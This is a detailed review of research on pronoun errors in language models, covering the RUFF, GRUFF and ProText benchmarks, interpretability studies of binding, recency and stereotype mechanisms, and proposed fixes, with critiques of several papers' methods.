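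GPT-4o and Claude also show that a model can learn to use neopronouns well. Ovalle and colleagues report that the GPT-4 and Claude models use byte-pair encoding too, so a tokeniser that keeps every neopronoun whole is probably unnecessary.

The other proposed cause is that models memorise which pronouns go with which names. This explains errors that tokenisation can't, since "he" is a single token whether it follows "Sophia" or "David". It also fits the low accuracy for neopronouns with names like Margaret. But it doesn't explain why models have trouble with "xe" after a unisex name, which is better explained by the word's rarity. New tokens might therefore help someone who uses "xe" but not a Sophia who uses "he".

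### Learning one person's pronouns

Jacobs and Grobol propose a system in which a speaker starts with expectations about pronouns from the surrounding community and revises them for each person after hearing how others refer to that person. The system can add new pronouns, represent people who alternate between several sets, and handle people who prefer no pronouns at all. It is also meant to adapt quickly when someone's pronouns change, possibly after a single example. The paper reports no experiments, so it is unknown whether the system would adapt this quickly.

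A much simpler formula of the same general kind shows what learning from one example requires. Suppose a speaker has heard $n$ pronouns for Sophia, of which $n_p$ were the pronoun $p$. If $P_0(p)$ is how likely the speaker thought $p$ was beforehand, and $\alpha$ is the weight of that expectation, then

$$P(\text{next pronoun is }p)=\frac{n_p+\alpha P_0(p)}{n+\alpha}$$

Say the speaker initially gives "he" a probability of 1% because of the name, and then hears only "he":

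| Weight of the expectation ($\alpha$) | After one "he" | After five |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91% | 98% |
| 1 | 51% | 84% |
| 10 | 10% | 34% |

All three speakers began with the same expectation, but only the first learned much from one example. Jacobs and Grobol predict that someone with many friends who use pronouns other than "he" and "she" will adapt more easily.

A speaker with a weight of 0.1 learns fast, but it would also go from 1% to 91% after a typo, because the formula treats every pronoun as intentional. Raising the weight protects against typos but makes the speaker slower to accept that a Sophia really uses "he".

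A declaration can help because it can count for more than a pronoun used in passing. If it counted as 100 examples, even the most rigid speaker in the table would reach 91%. Who makes the declaration also matters, since Sophia's own statement is better evidence than a stranger's guess. Jacobs and Grobol leave this to future work, along with the idea that people close to Sophia might deserve more weight than others.

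## Occupations and a second person in the text

A model may change a given pronoun because a job title suggests a gender, much as a name like Sophia does, or because it attaches a second person's pronoun to the wrong person. The wrong word may be the same in both cases. Suppose a model replaces an accountant's "her" with "his". If it does this because it assumes accountants are men, the change is silent substitution, like Claude's correction of Sophia's "his". But it may instead have confused the accountant with a client who uses "he", and the accountant's presumed gender may have nothing to do with that error.

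### The accountant and the taxpayer

Gautam and colleagues introduced pronoun fidelity as a task in 2024 and built the RUFF dataset to measure it. Each item is a very short story about one or two people, none of whom has a name:

| Part of the item | Example |
|---|---|
| Introduction | "The accountant had just eaten a big meal so her stomach was full." |
| First distractor | "The taxpayer needed coffee because their day had started very early." |
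| Up to four more distractors | "Their sleep had been fitful." |
| Task sentence, with the blank | "The accountant was asked about ___ charges for preparing tax returns." |

The answer is "her". A distractor is a sentence about a second person who uses a different pronoun. The first distractor mentions that person explicitly, and any later ones refer to them only by pronoun.

The researchers wrote 180 task sentences, one for each combination of 60 occupations and three grammatical forms. They worded each sentence so that the blank can refer to only one of the two people. For example, a blank for the person who charges for preparing tax returns can't refer to the taxpayer. Combining the sentences with ten introductions for each form and four pronoun sets (he, she, they and xe) produces 7,200 items without distractors. Adding one to five distractors brings the total to more than 5 million items,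 from which the researchers drew samples of 2,160.

People find this very easy. Two people each filled in 600 blanks and got 99.8% right. Each made one mistake, on different items.

The researchers tested 37 models with between 11 million and 70 billion parameters. Nine were encoder-only models such as BERT, which use the words on both sides of a blank and aren't designed to write continuations. Twenty were decoder-only base models, which process text from left to right, as most current chatbots do. The other eight were chat models.

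### With one person in the text

Without an introduction, all the models tended to prefer "he", but an introduction with "her" usually overcame that preference. Every model scored above the 25% expected from random guessing among four pronouns, and the best, an encoder-only model called MosaicBERT, reached 95%. Overall accuracy was highest for "he", significantly lower for "she", and significantly lower again for "they" and "xe".

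Whether "xe" or "they" was harder depended on the model. BERT-large got 78% of the "xe" items right but only 60% of the "they" items. The OPT and Pythia models with fewer than 2.7 billion parameters scored below chance on "xe", some close to zero. Decoder-only models with about 6.7 billion parameters or more did better on "xe" than on "they", and the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 got 96% of the "xe" items right. A large enough model can evidently reuse a rare word it has just been given. Gautam and colleagues suggest that the models' trouble with "they" may mirror the difficulty people have with it when it refers to one specific person.

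However, when a story has only one person in it, a model can get every pronoun right by copying the one it was given, without tracking whom it refers to.

### With two people in the text

Adding one distractor lowered accuracy by 34 percentage points on average. Accuracy would fall by about this much if a model copied the most recent pronoun in about a third of its answers and was otherwise unaffected.

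Adding more distractors made the decoder-only models steadily worse. With five, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 got 37% right, not far above chance. The encoder-only models did worst with one distractor and then partly recovered, and MosaicBERT scored 87% with five. The researchers suggest that a model that uses the text on both sides of a word connects the two mentions of the accountant more easily, and that training on predicting the next word makes a model more likely to repeat recent words.

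RUFF is also easier than it could be, because the correct pronoun always comes first. A program that copied the first pronoun it found would get every item right. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a model keeps track of people, though a low score is fairly good evidence that it doesn't.

One might expect a model to do better if it works through the problem before answering. In the original tests, asking a chat model called FLAN-T5 to think step by step made it worse. Gautam (2026), in *Training in Step-by-Step Formal Reasoning Improves Pronominal Reasoning in Language Models*, then tested six models that DeepSeek had trained further on solutions written by R1, mostly in maths, code and logic. Compared with the originals, their accuracy rose by 31% in relative terms, averaged over six datasets that included RUFF with no distractor and with one. (A rise from 40% to 52% would be a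 relative gain of about that size.)

Most of the models still did only slightly better than chance when the text mentioned two people, and a distractor still lowered performance. Better reasoning may not explain most of the gain in pronoun fidelity. When Gautam compared versions of four of the models, all from the Qwen family, ordinary training in following instructions helped more than R1's solutions did.

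The reasoning these models wrote out shows both kinds of influence. In it, the models sometimes worked out the referent from sentence structure or from which person was mentioned closest to the pronoun, and sometimes relied on gender stereotypes about names and occupations. They also sometimes treated neopronouns as typos, as R1 did with "vi". But a written explanation doesn't necessarily show what produced the answer, so it isn't enough to establish which influence caused a particular error.

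All of these models are open and have at most 70 billion parameters. The RUFF study left out closed models, partly to keep the test items out of future training data. The results therefore don't show how large the effect is in the strongest commercial models of 2026. The 34-point figure is also not an estimate of how often users will see such errors, because RUFF uses fixed sentences, which matched free text poorly in the 2025 comparison of misgendering tests.

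### Repetition or stereotype

To find out where the errors came from, Gautam and colleagues compared each wrong answer with two pronouns: the distractor's, and the one the same model chose for the task sentence when it had no introduction. Suppose a model's choice without an introduction is "his". If it then reads that the accountant uses "her" and the taxpayer uses "their", its possible errors are:

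| Answer | Type of error |
|---|---|
| "their" | Repetition of the other person's pronoun |
| "his" | Return to the model's default |
| "xyr" | Neither |

Repetition and defaults together accounted for 74–93% of the errors that the researchers could classify. This result is less conclusive than it seems because there are only three wrong pronouns to choose from, so even random errors could fall into these two categories up to two thirds of the time.

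The figures for repetition alone are more convincing. In the decoder-only models, repetition's share of the errors grew with the number of distractors and levelled off just below 85%, compared with about a third if errors were random. In the encoder-only models, repetition's share fell and that of defaults grew. Larger models generally repeated the distractor more often, while smaller ones were more likely to return to their defaults.

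So in the kind of model people chat with, most errors on RUFF look like confusion between people. Only the default errors resemble silent substitution, and some of those may not involve a stereotype. A model that associated accountants with men should prefer "he", "him" and "his" alike. An early version of the paper checked this by correlating each model's choices across the three forms. For the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, the correlation between subject and possessive forms was 0.55, but object forms had almost no correlation with either (0.00 and −0.01). Its default may therefore depend as much on the sentence's wording as on the occupation.

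The researchers had to exclude every error where the distractor's pronoun was also the model's default. If the taxpayer uses "his" and the default is "his", then "his" for the accountant could come from either source. Because the models strongly favoured "he", this exclusion probably removed many of the items with a "he" distractor, where "he" is most likely to replace another person's pronoun.

Changing only the taxpayer's pronoun would help to separate the two causes. Here is how two hypothetical models would fill the accountant's blank, when the introduction gives "her":

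| Taxpayer's pronoun | Model that infers "his" from the job | Model that repeats the latest pronoun |
|---|---|---|
| No taxpayer | "his" | "her" |
| "his" | "his" | "his" |
| "their" | "his" | "their" |
| "xyr" | "his" | "xyr" |

The two models give the same answer only in the second row, where both use the wrong pronoun for the accountant. A researcher who tested only that row could not tell a stereotype from a mix-up.

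Real models won't be as tidy as this. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (Trinley, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) found that the given pronoun, the latest pronoun and the stereotype compete inside the same model.

### When only the other person has a pronoun

RUFF shows that models can replace a person's given pronoun with another person's. In *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models*, Kumar, Flint and colleagues (2026) tested whether another person's pronoun also affects a model's guess about someone with no given pronoun. They used 360 sentence templates such as "The mechanic called to inform the customer that BLANK had completed the repair." The blank refers to the mechanic, whose gender is unknown, and the model had to choose between "she" and "he".

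The researchers then added a sentence at the start, in which the mechanic tells the customer that "her" or "his" car will be ready in the morning. This reveals the customer's gender but not the mechanic's. As a control, they tried irrelevant sentences without pronouns, such as "The sky is blue." They ran each version at least 200 times on five open models with 7 to 22 billion parameters, and offered "she" first in half the runs.

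The customer's pronoun changed the choice in all five models, usually towards the same gender. Except in Llama 3.1, it had a much larger effect than the irrelevant sentences did. "Her" had a larger effect than "his", possibly because three of the models already leaned towards "he", which left less room for "his" to push them further.

Stereotypes mattered less when the extra sentence was included. The researchers compared the models' choices with ratings of how feminine people consider each role, which were available for 279 of the templates. Without the extra sentence, the choices correlated significantly with the ratings in every model except Gemma 3, though the order of the two options was generally a better predictor. With the extra sentence, only Llama's correlation remained significant, and only when the customer was "he". In most of the models, the customer's pronoun then predicted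 the answer better than any other feature the researchers measured.

These answers are gendering, which the test forces by offering only "she" and "he". They are not silent substitutions, because the mechanic has no given pronoun to replace. The result matters more for measuring stereotypes, because a bias that shows up in an isolated sentence may disappear when another sentence is next to it.

Much of the shift could be confusion about which person the blank refers to. When the researchers asked the models to choose between the two people, accuracy ranged from 45% for Qwen 2.5 to 74% for Phi-4 and Gemma, where chance is 50%. If a model links the blank to the customer instead of the mechanic, it can write "she" and still be using the customer's pronoun correctly. There is also no human baseline, so we don't know how much the extra sentence would sway people.

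Kumar and colleagues make a stronger claim as well. They report that in 19–52% of 180 sentence pairs, depending on the model, the answer depended on the other person's pronoun in a way that simple repetition can't explain. Their test looks at each pair in both orders. If the two pronouns are $X_1$ and $X_2$, each coded as 1 for one gender and −1 for the other, a pair counts when

$$\left|\langle X_1X_2\rangle-\langle X_1X_2\rangle'\right|>\left|\langle X_1\rangle-\langle X_1\rangle'\right|+\left|\langle X_2\rangle-\langle X_2\rangle'\right|$$

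Angle brackets denote averages, and dashes mark the second order. The left-hand side measures how much the relationship between the pronouns changes when the order changes, and the right-hand side measures how much each pronoun changes by itself.

The formula printed for the left-hand side is a problem, though. It works out to $\langle X_1\rangle\langle X_2\rangle$, the product of the separate averages, where one would expect a measure of how often the two pronouns go together. Writing the averages as $a$ and $b$ in one order and $a'$ and $b'$ in the other, all of them between −1 and 1,

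$$|ab-a'b'|=|a(b-b')+b'(a-a')|\le|a-a'|+|b-b'|$$

So no pair could count under the printed formula. The reported percentages must come from a different calculation, or the paper misstates the one it used. The shift towards the customer's pronoun doesn't depend on this test.

### The same task in German

German nouns and articles mark gender, so a male vet is "der Tierarzt" and a female vet is "die Tierärztin". Mewes, Lauscher and Gautam (2026), in *GRUFF*, adapted the task to German to see whether the extra marking helps.

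The researchers kept RUFF's 60 occupations and its range of zero to five distractors, and used German's four grammatical cases. The four pronoun sets are "er" (he), "sie" (she) and the neopronouns "en" and "xier". Each set goes with a matching form of the noun, including two gender-neutral forms, "de Tierarzte" and "dier Tierarzt\*in". They tested seven models, four encoder-only and three decoder-only, on samples of 2,880 items. Three native speakers filled in 600 blanks without a mistake.

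Averaged over all the versions with an introduction, the models' accuracy was:

| Pronoun | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| er | 66.5% | 10.6 |
| sie | 63.2% | 12.6 |
| xier | 66.7% | 29.5 |
| en | 23.5% | 26.1 |

In German, the difference between "er" and "sie" isn't statistically significant, whereas in English "he" was clearly ahead of "she". Mewes and colleagues attribute the more equal results in German to the repeated gender cue from the noun. In one of their items, a vet needs coffee because she got up early, and the next sentence, about the vet's weekends, has a blank for the pronoun. In an English version, only "she" would mark the vet's gender. In the German one, five words do: "die" and "Tierärztin" in each sentence, and "sie" in the first.

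This matters most when a model loses track of the introduction. An English model then has only "the vet" as a cue and tends to choose "he", which is wrong for vets who use "she". A German model still has "die Tierärztin" in the same sentence as the blank, which points to "sie" as clearly as "der Tierarzt" points to "er". Without any introduction, the German models chose the matching pronoun almost every time for both feminine and masculine nouns.

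The explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it, because the German and English tests used different models. The near-perfect scores also mean that a model can do well on "er" and "sie" by following grammar and ignoring the pronoun it was given. GRUFF always matches the noun to the pronoun, so it has no case like Sophia and "his book", such as a person the text calls both "der Tierarzt" and "sie".

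Accuracy still fell sharply with distractors, even though the noun showed the person's gender, and most errors again repeated the distractor's pronoun. Such repetitions made up 72% of Llama 3.3's errors with one distractor and 84% with five. In the encoder-only models, they made up between 79% and 95%. These errors may be easier to notice in German than in English. "The accountant" followed by "his" reads smoothly, but a German reader who sees "er" after "die Tierärztin" will probably think the sentence is about someone else.

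A few errors look more like the models replaced the pronoun based on the occupation. In the object form, they tended to use "ihn" (him) for hairdressers, planners and chefs and "sie" (her) for counsellors, cashiers and brokers, sometimes even when the article and noun had a different gender. The researchers say this indicates stereotyping, but hairdressers are not usually stereotyped as male, or brokers as female. Like the English defaults, the pattern also didn't hold reliably across grammatical cases.

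Without an introduction, the models almost never chose the neopronouns "xier" or "en", even after a gender-neutral noun. An introduction helped "xier" much more than "en", and swapping the two gender-neutral noun forms left "en" at 23.3%. The researchers suspect that "en" is hard to learn because many German verbs end in the same two letters, while "xier" resembles no other German word. The average for "xier" matches that of "er", but its standard deviation is nearly three times as large, so people who use "xier" can rely on the models much less.

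## What happens inside the model

A wrong answer alone can't always show whether a model followed a stereotype or copied another person's pronoun. Trinley and colleagues therefore changed parts of open models' internal state to see which changes altered the pronoun.

The main example is a story in which each possible cause would produce a different word. A technician, referred to as "they", has been having a bad day. A customer, referred to as "she", has slept deeply. The technician then says that "___ had completed the repair".

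### Three candidate mechanisms

| Mechanism | What the model uses | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Group binding | The pronoun the text linked to the technician | "they" |
| Recency | The last pronoun in the story | "she" |
| Stereotype | The pronoun the model associates with technicians | "he" |

Only group binding keeps track of who is who. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) studied binding with simpler sentences, such as "Pete loves jam and Ann loves pie." To answer "Who loves pie?", a model relies partly on the pair's position in the list. This works well for the first and last pairs, but in the middle of a list of 20, position explained only about 20% of one small Gemma model's behaviour. The rest depended more on the words themselves.

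"Stereotype" is a loose label for the last mechanism, which Trinley and colleagues define as the pronoun a model prefers when the text gives none. These preferences often have little to do with the job. The smallest OLMo model preferred "he" for all 60 occupations, including nurses, and the 7-billion-parameter OLMo preferred "she" for nearly all of them, including technicians and firefighters. "Default pronoun" would be a better name for what these two models show.

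### Moving part of one run into another

A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer, it represents every token as a long list of numbers, which the next layer updates. The experiment, called an interchange intervention, changes some of this information partway through:

1. Run a source prompt, such as a story in which the technician is "she", and save the numbers at one layer, at the position where the answer is due.
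2. Run the base prompt, in which the technician is "they", up to the same layer.
3. Replace part of the base run's numbers with the matching part from the source run.
4. Let the model finish, and check which pronoun it now prefers.

If the transplanted part carries the technician's given pronoun, the answer should change from "they" to "she". The rest of the base run stays the same, so a change in the answer must come from the transplant.

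The difficulty is knowing which part to move, because information about a pronoun may be spread over thousands of numbers. The researchers used a method that learns a rotation $R$, which re-expresses the numbers along new directions. If $h_b$ and $h_s$ are the base and source states, and $M$ selects the directions to move, the new state is

$$h'=R^{-1}\big[(I-M)\,R\,h_b+M\,R\,h_s\big]$$

Training adjusted $R$ and the number of directions until the swap produced the pronoun that a given mechanism predicts. The researchers then tested the result on the 20% of the items they had kept out of training.

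The measure is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps after which the model gives the predicted pronoun. If binding predicts "she" for 100 swaps and the model answers "she" after 78 of them, the IIA is 0.78. Guessing among three pronouns would give about 0.33.

### Why three datasets

With three mechanisms and only three pronouns, one set of prompts can't separate everything. If a swap turns "they" into "she", the cause could be the technician's new pronoun or the customer's old one. The researchers therefore built three diagnostic datasets of 14,400 items each. In each, two mechanisms predict the same pronoun for the source prompt and the remaining one predicts something else:

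| Mechanisms that agree | Their pronoun | Mechanism set apart | Its pronoun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding and recency | "she" | Stereotype | "he" |
| Binding and stereotype | "he" | Recency | "she" |
| Recency and stereotype | "he" | Binding | "she" |

The printed examples don't quite fit this design. Their source prompts mention only the technician, so the most recent pronoun in them is always the technician's. The recency labels in the last two rows make sense only if they refer to the customer in the base prompt. This makes it harder to say exactly what the directions labelled "recency" encode.

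### All three are there

The researchers searched six models with 1 to 13 billion parameters and found directions for every mechanism in each of them. These are the best IIAs from the search for three of the models:

| Model | Binding | Recency | Stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.84 |

These scores don't prove that the mechanisms are separate, since two mechanisms may predict the same pronoun. To check, the researchers froze the directions they had learned for each mechanism and tested them on all three datasets. In Qwen, on the dataset that separates recency from the other two mechanisms, the recency directions scored 0.90, compared with 0.39 for stereotype and 0.32 for binding. On the dataset that separates stereotype from the other two, the binding directions scored highest at 0.94, followed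 by stereotype at 0.81 and recency at 0.53.

The other models showed broadly the same pattern, in which recency is distinct while binding and stereotype overlap. The overlap makes some sense because both connect a pronoun to the word "technician", binding through the story and stereotype through training. It also makes it harder to remove the stereotype without affecting the binding.

The paper also argues that the mechanisms sit at different depths in the network, but the evidence for this is weaker. In Llama, all three were easiest to find at layer 8. For the 7-billion-parameter OLMo, the paper gives layers 14, 14 and 16 in one place and 8, 6 and 0 in another.

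### How the mechanisms combine

Trinley and colleagues next combined the mechanisms in a simple model of the model, with each adding weight to the pronoun it favours. If binding predicts $g$, recency $r$ and stereotype $s$, the score of a pronoun $a$ is

$$\text{score}(a)=w_G\,[a=g]+w_R(r)\,[a=r]+w_S(s)\,[a=s]$$

where each square bracket is 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. Raising $e$ to the power of each score and dividing by the total turns the scores into probabilities.

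Suppose binding has a weight of 1, recency 1.5 and stereotype 0.5. Without the customer, "they" is also the most recent pronoun, so it scores 2.5 and has a probability of 82%. With the customer in the story, the recency weight goes to "she" instead. The probability of "they" falls to 31%, and that of "she" rises from 7% to 51%. A second person can therefore cause an error without weakening the binding between the technician and "they".

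In the study, the weights for recency and stereotype varied with the pronoun, and models differ greatly in how they treat "they". With one other person in the text, Llama 3.1 8B kept the "they" it was given 97% of the time, while Qwen2.5 7B did so less than 4% of the time.

The researchers fitted this mixture to ten models with up to 72 billion parameters and report that it accounts for 91% to 99.5% of their behaviour. That figure measures how similar the mixture's probabilities are to the model's, not the share of answers the mixture gets right. If a model gives "they" 50%, "she" 40% and "he" 10%, and the mixture predicts 40%, 50% and 10%, the similarity is about 0.99, even though the model favours "they" and the mixture favours "she".

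Simpler mixtures also scored well. Binding alone scored between 0.70 and 0.98. Removing binding from the full mixture left the score unchanged or higher in four of the ten models, and the researchers conclude that binding contributes little. This result may be partly due to the data. In stories without a customer, recency also predicts the correct pronoun, so the mixture can account for a correct answer without binding.

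### Two copying routes

An attention head is a component that finds relevant earlier tokens and brings information from them forward. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found that models copy text in two ways. Some heads copy token by token, which works even for nonsense. Others copy the meaning of a whole word, which also helps with translation. When they disabled 32 of the token-copying heads in Llama 2, the model paraphrased a sentence that it would otherwise have repeated exactly.

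Trinley and colleagues looked for the same two routes in their stories. They expected binding and stereotype to use the meaning-based route, which would retrieve the technician and a pronoun together, and recency to use the token-based one. They identified the heads with 50 examples, then disabled them on another 50:

| Route | Model | Heads disabled | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
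| Meaning | OLMo 2 1B | 11 | 94% | 16% |
| Meaning | Qwen2.5 7B | 29 | 88% | 30% |
| Meaning | Llama 3.1 8B | 11 | 100% | 96% |
| Token | OLMo 2 1B | 72 | 80% | 44% |
| Token | Qwen2.5 7B | 1 | 46% | 90% |

Disabling OLMo's 11 meaning-copying heads lowered its accuracy more than disabling 11 random heads, which lowered it by only 7 points, so the meaning-copying heads matter there. In Llama, disabling the meaning-copying heads lowered accuracy no more than disabling random heads did, which suggests that meaning copying is spread across more heads. Token copying generally involved many heads with small effects.

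The most surprising result is in the last row, where disabling a single head nearly doubled Qwen's accuracy. The researchers interpret this as evidence that the two routes compete, and that without the head that repeats "she", the model can retrieve the technician's pronoun. They report a similar gain of 40 points for Llama, but the accuracies listed beside it, 48% and 76%, differ by 28 points.

The example printed for the token-copying test poses a problem for this interpretation. The customer comes first, so the technician's pronoun is the most recent one. Repeating it would give the right answer, and disabling a head that does so shouldn't help. The paper also tracks the customer's pronoun in this test and doesn't specify which pronoun counts as accurate. The gain needs a clearer replication before anyone disables heads as a remedy.

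### What this suggests about Sophia

The study doesn't explain Claude's change from "his" to "her". It covers open, instruction-tuned models and people identified by occupation, with only the pronouns "he", "she" and "they". Each story has at most one other person. After the story, the model picks a pronoun from a randomly ordered list instead of writing freely, so all three pronouns appear just before its answer.

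Still, the three mechanisms help narrow down the possibilities:

| Text | Binding | Recency | Learned association |
|---|---|---|---|
| The technician and the customer | "they" | "she" | "he" |
| Sophia and "his book" | "he" | "he" | "she" |

In the Sophia sentence, binding and recency both support the given pronoun. Only the association between "Sophia" and "she" favors changing it, so confusion with another person can't explain the change. The association may have outweighed binding and recency, or training as a chat assistant may have added a fourth mechanism, a tendency to correct apparent typos.

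Results from an older model, GPT-2, make the change seem less like an ordinary result of predicting the next word. *How Language Models Prioritize Contextual Grammatical Cues?* (Amirzadeh, Alishahi and Mohebbi, 2024) tested models on Wikipedia biographies containing two to six words that indicated the person's gender, starting with the name. GPT-2 relied most on the last of these words when it predicted the next pronoun, whereas BERT relied most on the first. A model like GPT-2 should therefore give "his" more weight than "Sophia". But the words in each biography all indicated the same gender, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when they conflict.

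When Claude retyped the sentence, it may have copied the meaning rather than each token, which would have reproduced "his". Copying the meaning might carry over only that the book is Sophia's, and the name could then influence the pronoun. This is speculative, and Llama 2 kept the original "his" in the paraphrase that Feucht and colleagues print.

Models may also process names differently from occupations, so a finding about the word "technician" may not apply to the name "Sophia". In *GKnow*, Veloso and Schütze (2026) looked for circuits, the sets of connected components a model uses for a task, in Llama 3.1 8B and a 7-billion-parameter OLMo. Circuits for predicting gender from a name were the least useful for other gender tasks.

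### An experiment with names

A direct test of this would need prompts that differ only in the name, such as "Sophia is best known for his book" and "David is best known for his book". *APP* (2025) describes a similar task in which a model completes a question about whether Emily is a good friend, with a control version that replaces "Emily" with "that person".

The researchers could have a model retype the Sophia sentence and record the probabilities of "his" and "her" just before it writes the possessive. They could then copy the internal state at the name from the David run into the Sophia run. If "her" becomes much less likely, the name causes much of the change. Copying in the state at the pronoun from a "her book" run would show how much the given pronoun affects the model's choice.

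Comparing these probabilities when the model is told to copy the text exactly and when it is told to edit the text would help show whether it treats "his" as a possible error. Disabling the two kinds of copying head while the model retypes the text would test the idea about copying routes.

A version of the technician story with names would complete the design. Sophia's pronoun could be "they" and the editor's "he", so that binding would predict "they", recency "he" and the name "she". Outside researchers can't run these interventions on Claude, because Anthropic doesn't release Claude's internal state. They would first have to find an open model that makes the same substitution.

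### Context against learned associations

The Sophia sentence resembles a broader conflict between what a text says and what a model learned in training. In *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, Minder, Du and colleagues (2024) gave models false statements such as "Paris is in England" and told them to either use or ignore each statement. After training for the task, versions of Llama 3.1, Mistral and Gemma 2 answered as instructed 85–95% of the time.

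In each model, the researchers then found a single direction in one layer that controlled the choice. Pushing the internal state one way made "England" more likely, and the other way made "France" more likely. The same direction also worked in related models without the special training, so it probably reflects something the models had already learned.

A similar adjustment might help a model keep Sophia's "his", though Minder and colleagues didn't test pronouns. It would be less useful in the technician example, because both "they" and "she" come from the text. Relying more on the text would make the stereotypical "he" less likely, but it wouldn't help the model determine which of the other two pronouns refers to the technician.

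Models often follow the text they are given even when it contradicts their training. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) reports that four of five models did so at least 94% of the time in one setting. The paper also contrasts fluent false passages, which models usually accept, with mechanically altered ones, which look implausible. "Sophia … his" is closer to a mechanical alteration, while a declaration such as "Sophia uses he/him pronouns" gives the model a coherent reason for "his".

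A fix aimed at one component may not work across different sentences. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes an earlier finding that attention heads which favour the text can switch to favouring learned knowledge when the degree of conflict between the two changes slightly.

### Interventions and their effects

Veloso and Schütze tested a more direct remedy by disabling the neurons (individual units) most involved in stereotyped predictions. With 50 neurons disabled in Llama 3.1 8B, the average probability of the stereotyped answer fell from 68% to 47%. But on what they call factual prompts, such as those about a woman or a sister, the probability of the expected answer also fell, from 91% to 80%. Much of the apparent improvement therefore came from a general loss of information about gender.

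Their benchmark also counts "Mary … she" as factual knowledge, though they acknowledge this can be inaccurate. A developer who tried to preserve all such knowledge might preserve the association that misgenders Sophia.

Further training has produced larger gains, mostly for neopronouns. The best small Pythia model of Ovalle and colleagues reached 58.4% accuracy on "xe" when half of its training biographies used that pronoun and each form had its own token. Training on written-out reasoning is less reliable. Gautam found that it helped most models, but the 70-billion-parameter Llama got worse at RUFF without distractors and at *MISGENDERED*. That Llama was the only model already trained to follow instructions.

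A developer can also correct a model's output without changing the model. In *MisgenderMender* (2024), GPT-4 fixed 97% of the misgendering errors in text written by language models, and human annotators judged only 4.6% of its edits unnecessary. Most of the edits were to single sentences without context, so the study didn't test whether GPT-4 could distinguish between two people in a longer passage.

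Finding the errors was harder than fixing them. GPT-4's best F1 score on text from language models was 55.9 out of 100. F1 combines the share of real errors that a system finds with the share of its reports that are correct. If both shares were 56% and GPT-4 fixed 97% of the errors it found, it would correct only about 54% of all the errors.

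## Pronouns changed in rewriting and summaries

People often ask a language model for a new version of a finished text, such as a more formal email, a summary or a translation. Hadas Kotek, who researches gender bias in language models, points out that these users probably expect the facts to stay the same, including everybody's pronouns. A rewrite mostly reuses what the user wrote, unlike a continuation, which needs new sentences about a person. A researcher can therefore compare the rewrite with the original to see what the model changed.

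### The texts and rules of ProText

Kotek and three colleagues at Apple built *ProText*, published in March 2026, to test this kind of task. They had 100 native English speakers from Ireland, India and the United States write 640 texts, mostly messages, emails and notes averaging 66 words. They told each writer what kind of word to use for the main person, which gender that word should suggest, and whether to use "he", "she", "they" or no pronoun.

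| Kind of word | Texts | Suggests a man | Suggests a woman | Suggests neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | 200 | Asher | Ava | Amari |
| Occupation | 180 | doctor | nurse | artist |
| Title | 130 | Mr. | Ms. | Dr. |
| Kinship term | 130 | husband | wife | partner |

The researchers allowed the models to keep the original pronouns, leave them out or use "they" when rewriting. They counted it as an error if a model added "he" or "she" where the original had neither (gendering) or changed a gendered word so that it referred to a different gender (misgendering).

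Changing "they" to "she" counts as gendering under the wording of the rules, since "they" has no gender to alter, but the paper also calls it misgendering. The difference matters because a person whom the text calls "they" has a given pronoun, and writing "she" replaces that pronoun without telling the reader.

The rules also allow a model to change "he" to "they". One text mentioned a florist and "his card", and Gemini's version called the florist "they". The researchers saw this when the pronoun went against the job's stereotype or the job had no clear stereotype, but never when the pronoun matched the stereotype. A model may therefore be more likely to change "he" to "they" for a male florist than for a male firefighter, and the misgendering rate wouldn't show the difference. Kotek writes that the team "agonized" over this rule, because calling a transgender person "they" instead of "he"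 or "she" can be a slight.

### What two models did with the texts

In April 2025, the researchers asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash to rewrite every text as journalism and, separately, to make it funnier. Claude 3.5 Sonnet labelled the pronouns in the rewrites, and people checked its labels. When Claude labelled a rewrite as having no pronoun for the main person, it was right only 43% of the time.

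When the original text used "he" or "she", the models misgendered the main person in fewer than 5% of cases. When it used "they" or no pronoun, the models often added "he" or "she". These additions followed stereotypes, with the models tending to call nurses "she" and doctors "he". If the word for the person suggested neither gender, as with "healthcare worker", the models chose "he" more often than "she".

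Titles and kinship terms caused the most errors, and occupations caused the fewest. Kotek suggests that developers may have done more to fix the problem for occupations because older tests of gender bias mostly use occupations. She adds that words like "Mrs." and "husband" may have a stronger link to gender, which alone could explain the difference.

The rules may also contribute, because they allow pronouns that match "available gender cues" in the text but don't specify whether a noun like "husband" is such a cue. If a text mentions "my husband" without a pronoun and the model writes "he", it has added a gendered pronoun, but few readers would call that an unfounded guess.

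The figure of under 5% comes from fairly easy cases. *ProText* has no "mom" with "he", no man's name with "she" and no woman's name with "he", because the writers found these combinations confusing and often produced inconsistent texts. The only clashes between a word and "he" or "she" are in 40 texts about occupations, such as one about a firefighter who uses "she". The low rate therefore doesn't show whether either model would have kept "his" in a text about someone named Sophia.

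The study is also small, with two models and two prompts. Kotek says reviewers asked for more, and she confidently predicts that the results would be the same, but newer models have since replaced both of the ones she tested.

### Mrs. Thompson and the social worker

One text is a message about a Mrs. Thompson, who has sorted out the plans for the next day. The message calls Mrs. Thompson "they" three times, once in a quotation from someone called Jenny. When GPT-4o turned the message into journalism, it handled each "they" differently:

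| Original | Rewrite | What happened to "they" |
|---|---|---|
| "They've been on top of everything" | "she has meticulously managed all details" | Replaced with "she" |
| Jenny: "They've got it all locked down" | The same words | Kept |
| "they'll handle it" | "Mrs. Thompson is prepared to address them" | Replaced with the name |

GPT-4o could evidently reproduce "they", since it did so inside the quotation, where journalists are supposed to keep the exact words. Outside the quotation, where it could rephrase, the title seems to have influenced its choice of pronoun more than the given pronoun did.

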